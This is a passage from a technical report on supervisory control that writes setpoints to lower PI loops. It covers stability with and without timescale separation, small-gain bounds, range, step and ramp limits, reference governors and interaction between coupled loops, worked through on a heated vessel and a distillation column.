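The simulations show that some limit is necessary. The optimiser was unstable on the actual plant with a step size that would have let it converge if the plant settled instantly. Reducing the step size to just below the calculated limit restored convergence.

In some systems, the lower layer has to be fast for the upper one to work at all. *Sensitivity-Conditioning* (Picallo, Bolognani and Dörfler, 2021) gives an example with two variables. The slow variable grows on its own, and only the response of the fast variable holds it back. The pair is unstable unless the designer speeds up the fast variable by more than a factor of two. If that is physically impossible, the designer has to slow down the other variable, which makes the whole system sluggish.

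### Stability without timescale separation

Slowing the supervisor down is not always necessary. *A Stability Condition for Online Feedback Optimization without Timescale Separation* (Bianchi and Dörfler, 2024) considers the same kind of optimiser and gives a condition under which the system is stable at any gain. Roughly, the plant's tendency to settle and the supervisor's tendency to return to its own preferred setpoint must together outweigh the influence that the plant and supervisor have on each other. The gain multiplies both the supervisor's return and its reaction to the plant, so it cancels out of the comparison.

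In one of Bianchi and Dörfler's examples, an oscillating linear plant just meets this condition. Hauswirth and colleagues' earlier limit would have guaranteed stability only for gains below 10.1. Bianchi and Dörfler run the plant at a gain of 100, and it quickly reaches the new optimum whenever a disturbance changes. At much higher gains it still converges, but it overshoots and oscillates. In a second example, with limits on the input, high gains make the supervisor jump between the lower and upper limits. Such jumps would wear out a valve, and a proof of stability does not rule them out.

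A designer can always meet the condition by adding a penalty for moving away from a preferred setpoint, but the supervisor then meets its original objective less well. Suppose the original objective is to keep the vessel at 60 °C and the preferred setpoint is 50 °C. To meet the condition, the supervisor has to weight departures from 50 °C more heavily than departures from 60 °C, so the vessel settles below 55 °C.

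Later work reduces the need for a slow supervisor on particular kinds of plants. *Online Feedback Optimization for Monotone Systems without Timescale Separation* (Bianchi and Dörfler, 2025) covers plants in which a larger input never leads to a smaller state. The example loop is one, since raising its setpoint never cools the vessel. The paper's conditions depend only on where such a plant settles for each input, so an engineer need not know how quickly it settles. For linear plants, *Removing Time-Scale Separation in Feedback-Based Optimization via Estimators* (2025) adds an estimator, a dynamic model that runs alongside the plant and gives the optimiser an extra signal. This removes the need for a slow supervisor, but requires a model of how the plant moves as well as where it settles.

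Picallo and colleagues instead add a term to the fast layer's equations to anticipate changes in the slow layer. A supervisor with access only to setpoints cannot add this term, but in the example loop it can get a similar effect by writing the desired temperature plus 20 times its rate of change. For a ramp of 0.1 degrees per second, the setpoint then runs 2 degrees ahead of the desired temperature, which cancels the 2-degree lag.

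Faster sampling can make a system stable. Di Gregorio, Carnevale and Notarstefano (2026), in *Suboptimal and Reduced-Order MPC via Timescale Separation*, study a predictive controller that has time for only a few rounds of calculation between samples, and whose model leaves out fast parts of the plant such as a motor's electrical current or a low-level compensator. They prove that the system is stable if the controller samples fast enough. The plant then moves only a little between samples, so the unfinished calculation from the last sample is still a good starting point for the next. They tested this on a simulated two-link robot arm with a motor at only one joint. A rule that capped the write frequency would make such a design worse.

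### A slow supervisor can still be unstable

The previous section considered setpoints of the form r = r0 + g·y, which multiply the PI controller's feedback by 1 − g if writes are practically continuous. Now suppose the supervisor reads the temperature and writes the setpoint every T seconds, and let a = exp(−T/20). Between writes, a fraction a of any temperature deviation remains, and the new setpoint adds (1 − a)·g times the deviation. Each write period therefore multiplies the deviation by

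a + (1 − a)·g.

The deviation dies out only if this number is between −1 and 1, so g must be between −(1 + a)/(1 − a) and 1. The last column of the table shows what happens at the upper end of this range if a continuing flow of cold feed, equivalent to 10 points of heater power, starts just after a write.

| Write period | Lowest stable g | Lasting fall in temperature at g = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 300 s | −1.0 | 0.13 °C |
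| 60 s | −1.1 | 2.8 °C |
| 20 s | −2.2 | 6.2 °C |
| 5 s | −8.0 | 8.8 °C |

Writing setpoints less often narrows the range of supervisor gains that keep the system stable. For example, a supervisor with a 60 °C target might write every 300 seconds and lower the setpoint by 1.2 degrees for each degree that the vessel is too warm, or raise it by the same proportion when it is too cold. At 61 °C it writes 58.8 °C. Five minutes later the vessel has settled there, so the supervisor writes 61.4 °C, and the swings grow by 20 percent with each write. The combination is unstable even though the lower loop has fifteen time constants to settle between writes, far more than the rule of thumb requires.

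The rule r = 300 − 4y, which made the feedback five times as strong under continuous writing, is stable only if the supervisor updates the setpoint at least once about every 10 seconds. If it updates every 20 seconds, a one-degree deviation becomes 2.2 degrees in the opposite direction by the next update, and the swings grow until the heater reaches its limits.

This is consistent with the theorems on timescale separation, because they assume more than a slow supervisor. Carnevale and colleagues, for instance, also require that the supervisor's rule converge when applied to an ideal plant that settles instantly. On such a plant the temperature equals the setpoint, so the rule becomes r = r0 + g·r, which converges under repeated writing only if g is between −1 and 1. A sufficiently slow supervisor behaves almost as it would on the ideal plant, so if its rule is unstable there, waiting longer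 between writes will not make it stable.

At g = 1 with r0 = 0, the supervisor sets the target to the current temperature. Between writes, the PI controller holds the vessel at the last target. At the next write, any remaining deviation becomes part of the new target, and nothing pulls the vessel back to 60 °C. Writing less often reduces the shift from a single disturbance, since the PI controller has more time to recover before the target moves. But the shifts remain, and a series of disturbances can move the temperature arbitrarily far from 60 °C. A language model supervising a simulated plant has produced targets that followed the plant in this way.

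If g is above 1, the target moves further than the temperature did, and deviations grow with each write. At g = 1.1 and one write every 300 seconds, a one-degree deviation grows to 2.6 degrees after 50 minutes.

### Setpoints with and without feedback

None of these instabilities can occur if the supervisor chooses its setpoints without using measurements from the plant. In a linear loop, the temperature is the sum of a part caused by the setpoints and a part caused by disturbances, and a predetermined sequence of setpoints changes only the first part. In the example loop, that part is a weighted average of past setpoints, so it stays between the lowest and highest of them. If a supervisor alternates between 55 and 65 °C every 20 seconds, the temperature keeps swinging between 57.7 and 62.3 °C, but the swings do not grow.

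Such a sequence can still specify the wrong temperature, wear out the heater or push the loop into a range where the linear formulas no longer apply. It also cannot correct for anything unexpected. Bianchi and Dörfler find that their measurement-based optimiser handles unmeasured disturbances and errors in the plant model better than the common practice of computing setpoints offline from time to time. However, using measurements this way also makes instability possible.

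To tell which kind of supervisor a plant has, an engineer needs to trace all the supervisor's inputs. A supervisor that reads electricity prices, the weather forecast and the production schedule usually gets no information about the vessel. One that reads the heater's power consumption does, even if it doesn't read the thermometer. Suppose that, to save energy, it lowers the setpoint by 1.2 degrees for each percentage point of heater power above 40 percent, and raises it at the same rate when power is below 40 percent. Each extra degree in the vessel takes one extra point of power, so with writes every 300 seconds this rule produces the same growing swings as the supervisor that reads the temperature and overcorrects by 20 percent. Laboratory results, alarm counts and operators' notes can also carry feedback from the vessel.

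How often the supervisor takes readings matters too. If it measures the vessel once in the morning and then works through a fixed list of setpoints all day, it provides feedback once a day, however often it writes a setpoint. The lower loop handles every disturbance between readings. If the supervisor instead rewrites the list every minute from fresh readings, the interval that matters for stability is one minute.

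### The small-gain condition

A supervisor such as a neural network may have no single value of g to check, but the small-gain condition requires only an upper bound on how strongly the supervisor responds. The condition applies to two systems that influence each other. If each amplifies signals by at most some factor, and the product of the two factors is less than one, disturbances cannot keep growing as they go round the loop. *A Lyapunov-Based Small-Gain Theorem for Fixed-Time ISS* (Tang, Krstic and Poveda, 2025) traces the idea from early results for linear gains to later ones for nonlinear systems, and uses a new version to prove that certain optimisers work without timescale separation.

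In the example loop, the factor from setpoint to temperature is 1, because the temperature is a weighted average of past setpoints. Suppose someone can guarantee that the setpoint never departs from 60 °C by more than g times the largest temperature deviation so far, where g is now a positive number below 1. Let D be the largest deviation that the disturbances would cause under a constant setpoint, and M the largest deviation that actually occurs. The setpoints contribute at most g·M to the temperature deviation, so M is at most D + g·M, which means

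M ≤ D/(1 − g).

For the cold feed, D is 1.3 degrees. If g is 0.5, the temperature can deviate by at most about 2.7 degrees under any supervisor rule that satisfies the guarantee. This limit holds for any write period, even if writes are irregular or readings are stale, because the argument compares the setpoint with the largest deviation so far. It assumes that the heater stays within its limits and the loop remains linear.

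Under the guarantee as stated, the supervisor could not choose a different target while the vessel is at 60 °C. An engineer can add a fixed allowance b, so that the setpoint may differ from 60 °C by up to b plus g times the largest deviation. The bound becomes (D + b)/(1 − g). With an allowance of 5 degrees and the same g, the temperature stays within about 12.7 degrees of 60 °C. The allowance lets the supervisor choose other targets, and g limits how strongly it may respond to the plant.

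A lower loop that overshoots has a factor above 1. If the loop can amplify a badly timed sequence of setpoints by a factor of 1.5, g has to stay below 0.67. So the engineer needs to test the lower loop with sequences of setpoint changes as well as single steps.

The theorems described earlier have the same kind of condition. Hauswirth and colleagues point out that their limit on ε is a small-gain condition, with the supervisor's accumulating part treated as part of the plant. Bianchi and Dörfler's 2024 result requires weighting the preferred setpoint more heavily. For the vessel, this means that the supervisor moves the setpoint by less than one degree in the long run for each degree of temperature error.

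The condition is stricter than stability requires, because it does not depend on whether the supervisor counteracts or reinforces a deviation. It excludes the rule r = 300 − 4y even when the supervisor writes every 5 seconds, an interval at which the rule is stable and rejects disturbances better than the PI controller alone. It also excludes a supervisor that keeps adjusting the setpoint until an error is gone, since even a small lasting error would eventually move the setpoint arbitrarily far.

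This strictness also keeps the supervisor from taking over the lower loop's task. For rules of the form r = r0 + g·y, the small-gain condition keeps g between −1 and 1, so even a supervisor that writes continuously cannot cancel the PI controller's feedback or more than double it. The running-average rule that cancelled the integral action has a gain of exactly 1, just outside the permitted range.

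## What limits on range, step and ramp guarantee

The small-gain condition restricts how strongly a supervisor may respond to measurements, which is hard to verify when the supervisor is a neural network. Limits on the setpoint itself are easier to enforce, because a few lines of code between the supervisor and the lower loop can check every write, however the supervisor produced it. The guarantee such a limit provides depends on the lower loop. The figures below for the heated vessel were calculated for this report and assume that the heater stays between 0 and 100 percent.

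### A range limit on the vessel

Let r and y be the setpoint and temperature, measured relative to 60 °C, and let u be the heater power, measured relative to the 40 percent that holds the vessel at 60 °C. A range limit of ±R keeps r between −R and R. Without disturbances, y is a weighted average of past setpoints, so it also stays within ±R, however often the supervisor rewrites the setpoint. Cold feed can still lower the temperature by up to 1.3 degrees.

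The range limit also restrains a supervisor whose rule is unstable. If the setpoint must stay between 55 and 65 °C, the swings caused by the supervisor that overcorrects by 20 percent grow only until they reach those limits. The vessel's temperature then moves back and forth between them every five minutes, which is poor control but stays within the range.

The heater has much less protection. The path from setpoint to heater is

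(100s + 1)/(20s + 1) = 5 − 4/(20s + 1),

and 1/(20s + 1) is the temperature's response to the setpoint, so

u = 5r − 4y.

The command is largest when the setpoint is at the top of its range and the temperature is at the bottom, which gives 5R + 4R = 9R. The supervisor can reach this value with a single write of R after the vessel has settled at −R. With R = 4, the temperature stays between 56 and 64 °C, while the heater can range from 4 to 76 percent. If R exceeds 4.4 degrees, some sequence of setpoints can switch the heater off. If the supervisor made only slow changes, it could lower the setpoint by 40 degrees before the heater switched off.

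A narrow range also leaves room to replace the PI controller's response to disturbances. Under the rule r = 120 − y (in ordinary degrees), which doubles the feedback, cold feed lowers the temperature by 0.8 degrees, so the setpoint rises by only 0.8 degrees. Under the rule r = 300 − 4y, which makes the feedback five times as strong, the setpoint rises by 1.4 degrees. If the setpoint is rewritten almost continuously, a range of ±1.4 degrees is wide enough for either rule to work in full against this disturbance. With a larger disturbance, the setpoint would reach its limit and stay there, and the PI controller alone would handle the rest.

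### Step limits and the write period

Suppose the supervisor may also change the setpoint by at most 0.1R per write. The heater command is then highest if the vessel settles at −R and the supervisor raises the setpoint by 0.1R at each of the next 20 writes, until it reaches R.

The formula for the heater can be rearranged as

u = r + 4(r − y),

so the command depends on how far the setpoint is ahead of the temperature. Each write adds 0.1R to this lead. Between writes, T seconds apart, the lead shrinks by the factor a = exp(−T/20). Just after the twentieth write it is

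0.1R × (1 + a + a² + … + a¹⁹) = 0.1R × (1 − a²⁰)/(1 − a),

and the heater command is R plus four times that.

| Write period | a | Lead after 20 writes | Peak heater command |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 s | about 0 | 0.10R | 1.4R |
| 5 s | 0.78 | 0.45R | 2.8R |
| 1 s | 0.95 | 1.30R | 6.2R |
| 0.1 s | 0.995 | 1.91R | 8.6R |
| towards 0 | towards 1 | towards 2R | towards 9R |

This sequence gives the highest peak the two limits allow, because the setpoint stays as low as possible for as long as possible before it reaches R.

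The step limit cuts the possible peak from 9R to 1.4R when writes come every five minutes, but it has almost no effect at ten writes a second. A limit per write therefore reliably reduces the peak only if something also fixes the write period. An engineer might approve the 0.1R step for a supervisor that writes every 300 seconds. If a later software update makes the supervisor write every second, the possible peak more than quadruples, even though the step limit, the range limit and the PI controller are unchanged. Small commands also accumulated in the Boeing 737 MAX, although each one respected a limit.

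### Ramp limits

A ramp limit avoids this problem because it bounds the change per second. Let the setpoint move by at most ρ degrees per second. The setpoint's lead over the temperature, e = r − y, follows

de/dt = dr/dt − e/20.

The first term can add at most ρ per second, and the second removes a twentieth of the lead per second, so a lead that starts at zero never exceeds 20ρ. Substituting this into u = r + 4e gives a largest heater command of

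R + 80ρ.

For R = 10 degrees and ρ = 0.1 degrees per second, the bound is 18 points of heater power, compared with 90 points for the range limit alone. If ρ is above 0.1R per second, this bound exceeds the range limit's bound of 9R and is no longer useful. The ramp limit still lowers the peak, because the setpoint takes time to cross its range. At 0.1R per second, the sweep from −R to R takes 20 seconds and the heater command peaks at about 6.1R.

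A digital supervisor moves the setpoint in small steps instead of along a smooth line, which makes the peak slightly higher. With a step of ρT every T seconds, the bound becomes R + 4ρT/(1 − a). If the supervisor writes every 5 seconds, the bound is about R + 90ρ.

The ramp limit also restricts how the supervisor can respond to disturbances, which the range limit hardly does. When the cold feed arrives, the vessel starts to cool by 0.1 degrees per second. To double the feedback, the supervisor would have to raise the setpoint at the same rate, but the ramp limit allows only 0.01 degrees per second. Even if it starts raising the setpoint immediately at that maximum rate, the temperature still falls by about 1.15 degrees, compared with 1.3 degrees under the PI controller alone and 0.8 degrees with doubled feedback. A supervisor that writes every second can therefore still have little influence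 over fast disturbances, though it keeps its influence over slow ones because the setpoint can move 9 degrees in a quarter of an hour.

If the setpoint enters the controller only through the integral term, the heater command is a weighted average of past setpoints, so it also stays within ±R, even without a step or ramp limit.

### Badly timed setpoints in a poorly damped loop

The range limit bounds the vessel's temperature well because the example loop never overshoots. In a loop that oscillates, setpoints within ±R can drive the measurement far outside ±R.

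The damping ratio describes how quickly oscillations die out. At a ratio of 1 a simple second-order loop does not overshoot, and at 0 it oscillates for ever. At 0.2, the overshoot after a single setpoint change is

M = exp(−0.2π/√(1 − 0.2²)) = 0.53,

or 53 percent of the change. Suppose the measurement has settled at −R and the supervisor writes R. The measurement travels 2R to the new setpoint and overshoots by 53 percent of that distance, to about 2.05R. If the supervisor writes −R at exactly this moment, the next swing starts 3.05R away from its setpoint and overshoots to −2.6R. The following swings reach 2.9R and −3.05R. They approach a limit of

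R × (1 + M)/(1 − M), or about 3.2R.

This does not depend on frequent writes. Suppose the vessel gets a heavier heating element, which delivers its heat with a lag of 125 seconds, and nobody retunes the PI controller. The loop becomes 1/(2500s² + 20s + 1), which has a damping ratio of 0.2 and oscillates with a period of about 320 seconds. A supervisor does the most damage by writing once every 160 seconds. If it alternates between 59 and 61 °C at that interval, it can make the vessel swing between 56.8 and 63.2 °C.

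This can happen by accident. If a supervisor writes the highest permitted setpoint whenever the vessel is too cold and the lowest whenever it is too warm, and its readings are about 85 seconds old, its writes coincide with the turning points. Smoothing the setpoint does not help much, because the loop amplifies a smooth wave near the loop's own frequency by a factor of 2.55. A ramp limit helps only if it keeps the setpoint from crossing much of its range in half an oscillation.

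In a linear loop, a single recorded step test gives the worst factor. The engineer changes the setpoint by one degree and adds up every rise and fall in the measurement until it settles. For the poorly damped loop, the rises and falls are 1.53, 0.80, 0.42 and so on, which sum to 3.2. In the original example loop, the temperature rises by 1 and never falls, so its factor is 1. The heater command jumps by 5 and then falls by 4, which gives the factor of 9 found earlier.

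### How a reference governor works

A fixed limit has to be strict enough for the worst state the loop could be in, even though the loop is usually in a better one. A reference governor instead uses the present state to calculate how far the setpoint can safely move. *Reference and Command Governors for Systems with Constraints* (Garone, Di Cairano and Kolmanovsky, 2016) surveys these algorithms, which engineers add to an already stable loop without changing its controller.

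Suppose the vessel's power supply limits the heater to 60 percent, or u ≤ 20. The vessel has settled at 60 °C, and the supervisor's target is 70 °C. Writing 70 °C directly as the setpoint would send the heater to 90 percent.

The governor's designer first works out which pairs of state and setpoint are safe. A pair is safe if the loop never violates a constraint when it starts from that state and the setpoint is held forever. In the vessel, power peaks immediately after a setpoint increase and then falls to its resting value. A pair is therefore safe if 5v − 4y ≤ 20 and v ≤ 20, where v is the setpoint the governor sends to the controller.

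Most loops need a longer list of conditions, because the worst moment may come later. *Modeling and Constraint-Aware Control of Pressure Dynamics in Water Electrolysis Systems* (Ayubirad, Akbar and Ossareh, 2025) explains how to keep the list finite, using a result that Gilbert and Tan published in 1991. Checking a finite number of future steps is enough to cover all later ones if the loop is linear and stable, its state can be worked out from the constrained outputs, and the designer requires the resting value to lie slightly inside the limit. Engineers call the full set of safe pairs the maximal output admissible set.

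At each write, the governor then computes

v = v_old + κ(r − v_old),

with the largest κ between 0 and 1 that gives a safe pair. At κ = 1 the supervisor's request goes through unchanged, and at κ = 0 the old setpoint stays. In the example, v_old is 0 and r is 10, and the condition 5v ≤ 20 allows κ = 0.4. The governor sends 64 °C, and the heater goes to exactly 60 percent. Five seconds later the vessel has reached 60.9 °C, which makes a setpoint of 64.7 °C safe, so κ is 0.12. The setpoint continues to rise in this way and reaches the requested 70 °C after 55 seconds. A fixed ramp limit that kept the heater below 60 percent for the same request would take about 90 seconds. It would also slow down a request for 63 °C, which the governor passes on at once.

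The old setpoint is always a safe choice because, when the governor accepted it, the loop's whole future path under that setpoint satisfied the constraints. At the next write, the loop has moved one step along that path, and the rest of the path still satisfies them. So κ = 0 is available at every write, provided that the first pair was safe and the loop behaves as the model predicts. This holds even if the supervisor's request is late, erratic or absurd.

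### Guarantees under constant rewriting

*Robust Control of Constrained Linear Systems using Online Convex Optimization and a Reference Governor* (2026) places an optimiser that recomputes its setpoint at every time step above a stable loop. The optimiser only chooses setpoints that would be acceptable once the loop has settled, so the loop could still violate a constraint on the way there. A governor between the two corrects the requested setpoints so that the constraints hold even when the setpoint changes at every step. Frequent writes therefore do not by themselves remove the limits on what a supervisor can do.

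The guarantee covers only the constraints that someone has specified. Suppose the vessel's supervisor follows r = 120 − y and the cold feed arrives. The heater rises by about 10 points, well below the limit of 20, so the governor passes on every request unchanged and the supervisor doubles the feedback as before. The governor keeps the plant within its constraints, but the supervisor can still replace the lower loop's rule within them. The governor also reads the plant's state, which makes it part of the composite controller. To predict the heater's output near a constraint, an engineer has to know the governor's rule as well as the PI formula.

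Ayubirad and colleagues simulated a governor on an alkaline electrolyser, a device that uses electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen. The governor adjusts the command for the device's electric power so that the hydrogen pressure stays between 2.5 and 4.5 bar. Ten times a second, it computes the largest κ that satisfies 190 linear inequalities, which are computed in advance. They compared it with a filter that smooths every power change with a time constant of 14.5 seconds, tuned to be just slow enough for the largest change, from 3 to 14 kilowatts. For large changes, the governor's mean squared error in following the requested power was 59 percent lower than the filter's, and the electrolyser produced 4.7 percent more hydrogen. For a series of small changes, the governor never intervened, while the filter delayed all of them.

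The pressure nevertheless exceeded its limit slightly for a few samples during the 11-kilowatt increase. The governor's predictions came from a linear model, but the simulated electrolyser was nonlinear, and a proof about the model does not carry over to a plant that behaves differently.

### A ramp limit that depends on the margin

*Explicit Reference Governor for Continuous Time Nonlinear Systems Subject to Convex Constraints* (Garone and Nicotra, 2014) gives a formula for the speed at which the setpoint should move towards the request, so the governor does not have to search for κ at every write. The formula uses a Lyapunov function V, again as a measure of the plant's distance from its settled state. It also uses a value Γ, calculated for each setpoint, such that the plant cannot violate any constraint while V is at most Γ. In the simplest version the setpoint's speed is proportional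 to Γ − V, with extra factors that slow it near the request and near the edge of the permitted range.

This is a ramp limit that varies with the safety margin. In the vessel with the 60 percent heater limit, the setpoint may be up to 5 degrees ahead of the temperature when the vessel is at 60 °C, but only 2.5 degrees ahead at 70 °C. The setpoint moves quickly while its lead is well below the limit and stops when the lead reaches it. Garone and Nicotra prove that the constraints hold for any sequence of requests, including sudden jumps, as long as the loop settles under every constant setpoint. *Optimization-Free Constrained Control with Guaranteed Recursive Feasibility* (2026) also treats the setpoint's rate of change as the quantity to choose, again without solving an optimisation problem while the plant is running.

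Their proof assumes that the setpoint can change continuously. With periodic writes, a constraint might hold at every sample but be violated between samples. *Integrated Adaptive Control and Reference Governors for Constrained Systems with State-Dependent Uncertainties* (Zhao, Kolmanovsky and Hovakimyan, 2022) therefore tightens the constraints by the most the state could move in one sampling period. A longer period requires a larger margin, so a governor that updates the setpoint more often can use more of the plant's range.

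### Disturbances and uncertain models

A robust governor accepts a pair only if the constraints hold under every disturbance within a stated bound. *Robust Dynamic Safety Margins are Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2026) expresses the same idea as a distance, measuring how close the system would come to violating a constraint under the worst possible disturbances if the setpoint stayed constant.

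Protecting against disturbances reduces the choice of setpoints. With the heater limited to 60 percent and no disturbances, the vessel's governor would allow setpoints up to 80 °C. If cold feed may at any time require another 10 percentage points of power, the highest allowed setpoint is 70 °C, and if it may require 20, the highest is 60 °C. Castroviejo-Fernandez, Li and colleagues (2024) note in *Less Conservative Robust Reference Governors and Their Applications* that the set of safe pairs shrinks as the disturbance bound grows, and eventually becomes empty.

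To remedy this, they estimate the disturbance from the plant's outputs and cancel it through the actuator. The governor then has to allow only for the estimation error, which usually falls as the estimator collects more readings. They therefore replace the single safe set with a sequence of sets, one for each time step, and prove that a setpoint that is safe under one set remains safe under the next. The method requires a bound on how fast the disturbance can change. They demonstrate it in simulations of an aircraft with an uncertain elevator and with ice on its wings.

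Zhao and colleagues also cancel disturbances through the actuator, using an adaptive controller that keeps the real system within a known distance of an ideal one. Their governor works with the ideal system and leaves that distance as a margin. Both designs widen the choice of setpoints by changing the lower controller, so an engineer who has promised not to change that controller cannot use either.

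Nguyen (2026), in *Robust Data-Driven Output-Feedback Reference Governor with Quantified Model Uncertainty*, keeps the lower controller fixed and does not require an exact model. The method uses past setpoints and measurements to find every linear model that could have produced them, given a bound on the disturbances. It accepts a setpoint only if the predicted outputs stay within their limits for all of these models. Nguyen proves that if the system starts in a safe state, the constraints hold at every sampling instant, however the requested setpoints vary.

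In a simulated benchmark with two setpoints and two outputs, the governor could immediately move 84 percent of the way to the first request. It kept both outputs within their limits over twelve updates, although one request lay outside the permitted setpoint range. At one point that Nguyen examined in detail, the predicted worst case for an output with a limit of 1 was about 0.04 higher than the true worst case. Uncertainty about the plant accounted for less than 1 percent of this gap. The rest came from simplifications in the prediction, so a longer record would have done little to narrow the gap at that point.

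The guarantee holds only if the loop is linear, its coefficients are the same during operation as during the recording, and the disturbance bound is correct. The proof also requires the plant to pass a test of how prediction errors grow, which some stable plants fail. It does not show that the setpoint will ever reach the requested value, since a governor that held the old value for ever would satisfy every constraint. For nonlinear loops, *CPU- and GPU-Based Parallelization of the Robust Reference Governor* (2025) assumes that an inner controller has already stabilised the plant and that the governor has an accurate measurement of the plant's state.

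Nguyen keeps the set of models fixed while the governor is running. Oveissi and Goel (2026) show in *Constraint Enforcement via Reference Governor in Dynamic Mode Adaptive Control* that holding the old setpoint is not a reliable fallback when the model changes. Their system learns a model of the plant during operation and keeps adjusting both the controller and the governor's predictions, so a setpoint that was safe under the previous model may be unsafe under the new one. The safe setpoints may even lie beyond the old one, away from the requested setpoint, where no κ between 0 and 1 can reach them.

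Oveissi and Goel's governor searches all permitted setpoints and, if none is safe, picks the one with the smallest predicted violation. In two of their three simulations, an oscillator and a model of fluid flow, there were periods when no setpoint passed the check. The constraints held in the simulations, but Oveissi and Goel do not prove that they always will. The same difficulty arises with an ordinary governor if someone retunes the plant's PI controller. The safe set was calculated for the old tuning, so until an engineer recalculates it, even holding the present setpoint is not guaranteed to satisfy the constraints.

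## What changes when one supervisor writes to many loops

Coupling between loops can come from physical interaction in the plant, as when the level loop lets cold feed into the heated vessel, or from a supervisor that uses several measurements together to choose several setpoints. Either kind of coupling can occur without the other.

Skogestad and Postlethwaite (2005), in *Multivariable Feedback Control*, give an extreme example of coupling without physical interaction. Two men have offices in Britain and Norway, and each adjusts his own heater according to the temperature in the other's office. The two controllers therefore form a single feedback loop. This arrangement works, though poorly, if the controllers are tuned together and one has a negative sign.

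### Information the loop never had

Suppose the vessel's supervisor also reads the feed flow, which the temperature controller does not. When cold feed arrives that takes 10 points of heater power to offset, the supervisor immediately writes a setpoint of 62 °C, then lets it decay to 60 °C with a time constant of 100 seconds. The 2-degree error adds 10 points of heater power at once. As the setpoint decays, the integral term grows as fast as the proportional term shrinks, so the heater keeps supplying the extra 10 points and the temperature does not fall. With the PI controller alone, it would fall by 1.3 degrees. No rule that reads only the temperature can prevent a fall entirely, because it cannot respond until the temperature changes.

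This assumes an accurate flow reading and no delay. The setpoint never moves by more than 2 degrees, and the PI controller applies its usual formula. But an engineer now needs to know the feed flow to predict the heater's output.

With two loops, the supervisor's rule for the first setpoint might be r1 = r0 + g11·y1 + g12·y2. The lower controller C1 acts on r1 − y1, so the first actuator command is

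u1 = C1·r0 − (1 − g11)·C1·y1 + g12·C1·y2.

The second term is the same altered feedback as in the single-loop case. The third makes the first actuator respond to the second loop's measurement, although that measurement is not connected to C1. By setting g12 to K12/C1, the supervisor can give this response any form K12, subject to the same conditions on speed, noise and range as before.

Skogestad and Postlethwaite define decentralised control as a set of independent controllers, each with measurements and actuators that no other controller uses. The two PI controllers by themselves meet this definition. When g12 is nonzero, the composite controller does not, because y2 influences both actuators. If the supervisor includes such terms for every loop, every actuator can respond to every measurement, so the composite controller is centralised.

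Power grids already use one supervisor to write setpoints for many loops. Ishizaki and colleagues describe automatic generation control, in which a PI controller takes the average frequency deviation of all 16 generators in their model and sends each generator a reference for its mechanical power. Fixed participation factors determine each generator's share of the correction, so all 16 setpoints depend on a single number computed by the controller.

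Coordination can also destabilise loops that do not interact. Suppose two separate vessels each have the example loop, and a supervisor writes to both every 300 seconds. It raises each setpoint by 0.6 degrees for every degree that the loop's own vessel is too warm, and by another 0.6 degrees for every degree that the other vessel is too warm. If both vessels are one degree too warm, both setpoints rise by 1.2 degrees, and the deviation grows by 20 percent with each write. With either response alone, the deviation would die out. The small-gain condition must therefore apply to the sum of a setpoint's responses to all measurements.

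### Two setpoints on a distillation column

A distillation column separates a mixture by boiling it. Vapour, called the boilup, rises from the bottom, and part of the liquid that condenses at the top, called the reflux, flows back down. One loop adjusts the reflux to control the composition of the top product, and another adjusts the boilup to control the composition of the bottom product. Skogestad and Morari (1987), in *Implications of Large RGA Elements on Control Performance*, study a column whose top product contains 99 percent light component and whose bottom product contains 1 percent.

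For small changes from this state, measured after the column has settled,

top composition = 0.878 × reflux − 0.864 × boilup
bottom composition = 1.082 × reflux − 1.096 × boilup.

Compositions are in percentage points of light component, and flows are in percent of the feed rate. Skogestad and Postlethwaite give the same gains multiplied by 100 because they scale the variables differently. Solving the equations for the flows gives the flow changes the two loops must eventually make to reach new setpoints.

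| Change in top setpoint | Change in bottom setpoint | Reflux | Boilup |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0 | +39.9 | +39.4 |
| 0 | +1 | −31.5 | −32.0 |
| +1 | +1 | +8.5 | +7.4 |
| +1 | −1 | +71.4 | +71.4 |
| +0.8 | +1 | +0.5 | −0.5 |

A top product at 99 percent purity cannot really gain a full percentage point, but in the linear model a gain of a tenth of a point needs a tenth of the flow that a full point would.

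Raising both setpoints by one point takes 8.5 and 7.4 units of flow. Raising one and lowering the other by the same amount takes about 71 of each, roughly nine times as much. Increasing the light component in both products mainly requires sending slightly less material out of the top of the column. But making the top product richer and the bottom product leaner makes both purer, which is possible only by circulating much more liquid and vapour.

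If each setpoint is limited to a range of ±1, the supervisor can still demand anything from almost no change in the flows to a change of 71 percent of the feed rate.

### The relative gain array

The standard measure of interaction is the relative gain array (RGA), which Edgar Bristol introduced in 1966. Each of its numbers compares two gains from the same actuator to the same measurement:

λ = (gain with the other loops switched off) / (gain with the other loops holding their measurements constant).

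For a gain matrix G, the array is G multiplied, element by element, by the transpose of its inverse. With two loops it comes down to one number:

λ = 1/(1 − g12·g21/(g11·g22)) = 1/(1 − 0.935/0.962) ≈ 35.

A value of 1 means that the other loop makes no difference. In the column, one unit of reflux raises the top composition by 0.878 points if the boilup stays constant, but by only 0.025 if the bottom loop adjusts the boilup to hold its own composition. The bottom loop therefore cancels almost all of the reflux's effect. Skogestad and Postlethwaite treat values of about 5 to 10 or more, at the speeds that matter for control, as a sign that a plant is fundamentally difficult to control.

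This affects how engineers should test setpoint limits. If they raise the top setpoint by one point, the reflux settles 1.1 units higher with the boilup in manual mode, but 40 units higher with both loops in automatic.

The array can also miss interactions, because it detects only those that run in both directions. In the heated vessel, the feed valve affects the temperature but the heater does not affect the level, so λ is 1 however strongly the feed cools the vessel. Judging control from settled behaviour alone can also mislead. *Inadequacy of steady-state analysis for feedback control* (1990) presents a counterexample, a column that uses the two product flows as actuators. These flows must add up to the feed once the column settles, so the settled gain matrix has no inverse, and most experts had called the scheme "impossible".

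### Why separate limits are not enough

If engineers approve a highest and lowest value for each of eight setpoints, they can test these limits in 16 cases by moving one setpoint at a time. But there are 256 ways to set all eight to their extremes, and more than a million with 20 loops. A supervisor that writes all the setpoints at once can reach any of these combinations in one step, even though a human operator who adjusts one loop at a time may never have visited most of them.

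In a linear plant, engineers can change one setpoint at a time with all the loops running, record every actuator, and add up the largest effects instead of testing every combination. For the column's reflux, this gives 39.9 + 31.5 = 71.4. But the gains may differ at another operating point, so a joint limit that is correct at one feed rate may be far too loose at another. The condition number, the ratio of the plant's strongest to weakest response to combined actuator moves of the same overall size, is 142 for this column. *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* reports values from 150 to 6,800 across the operating points of a similar simulated column.

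### Limits on several setpoints together

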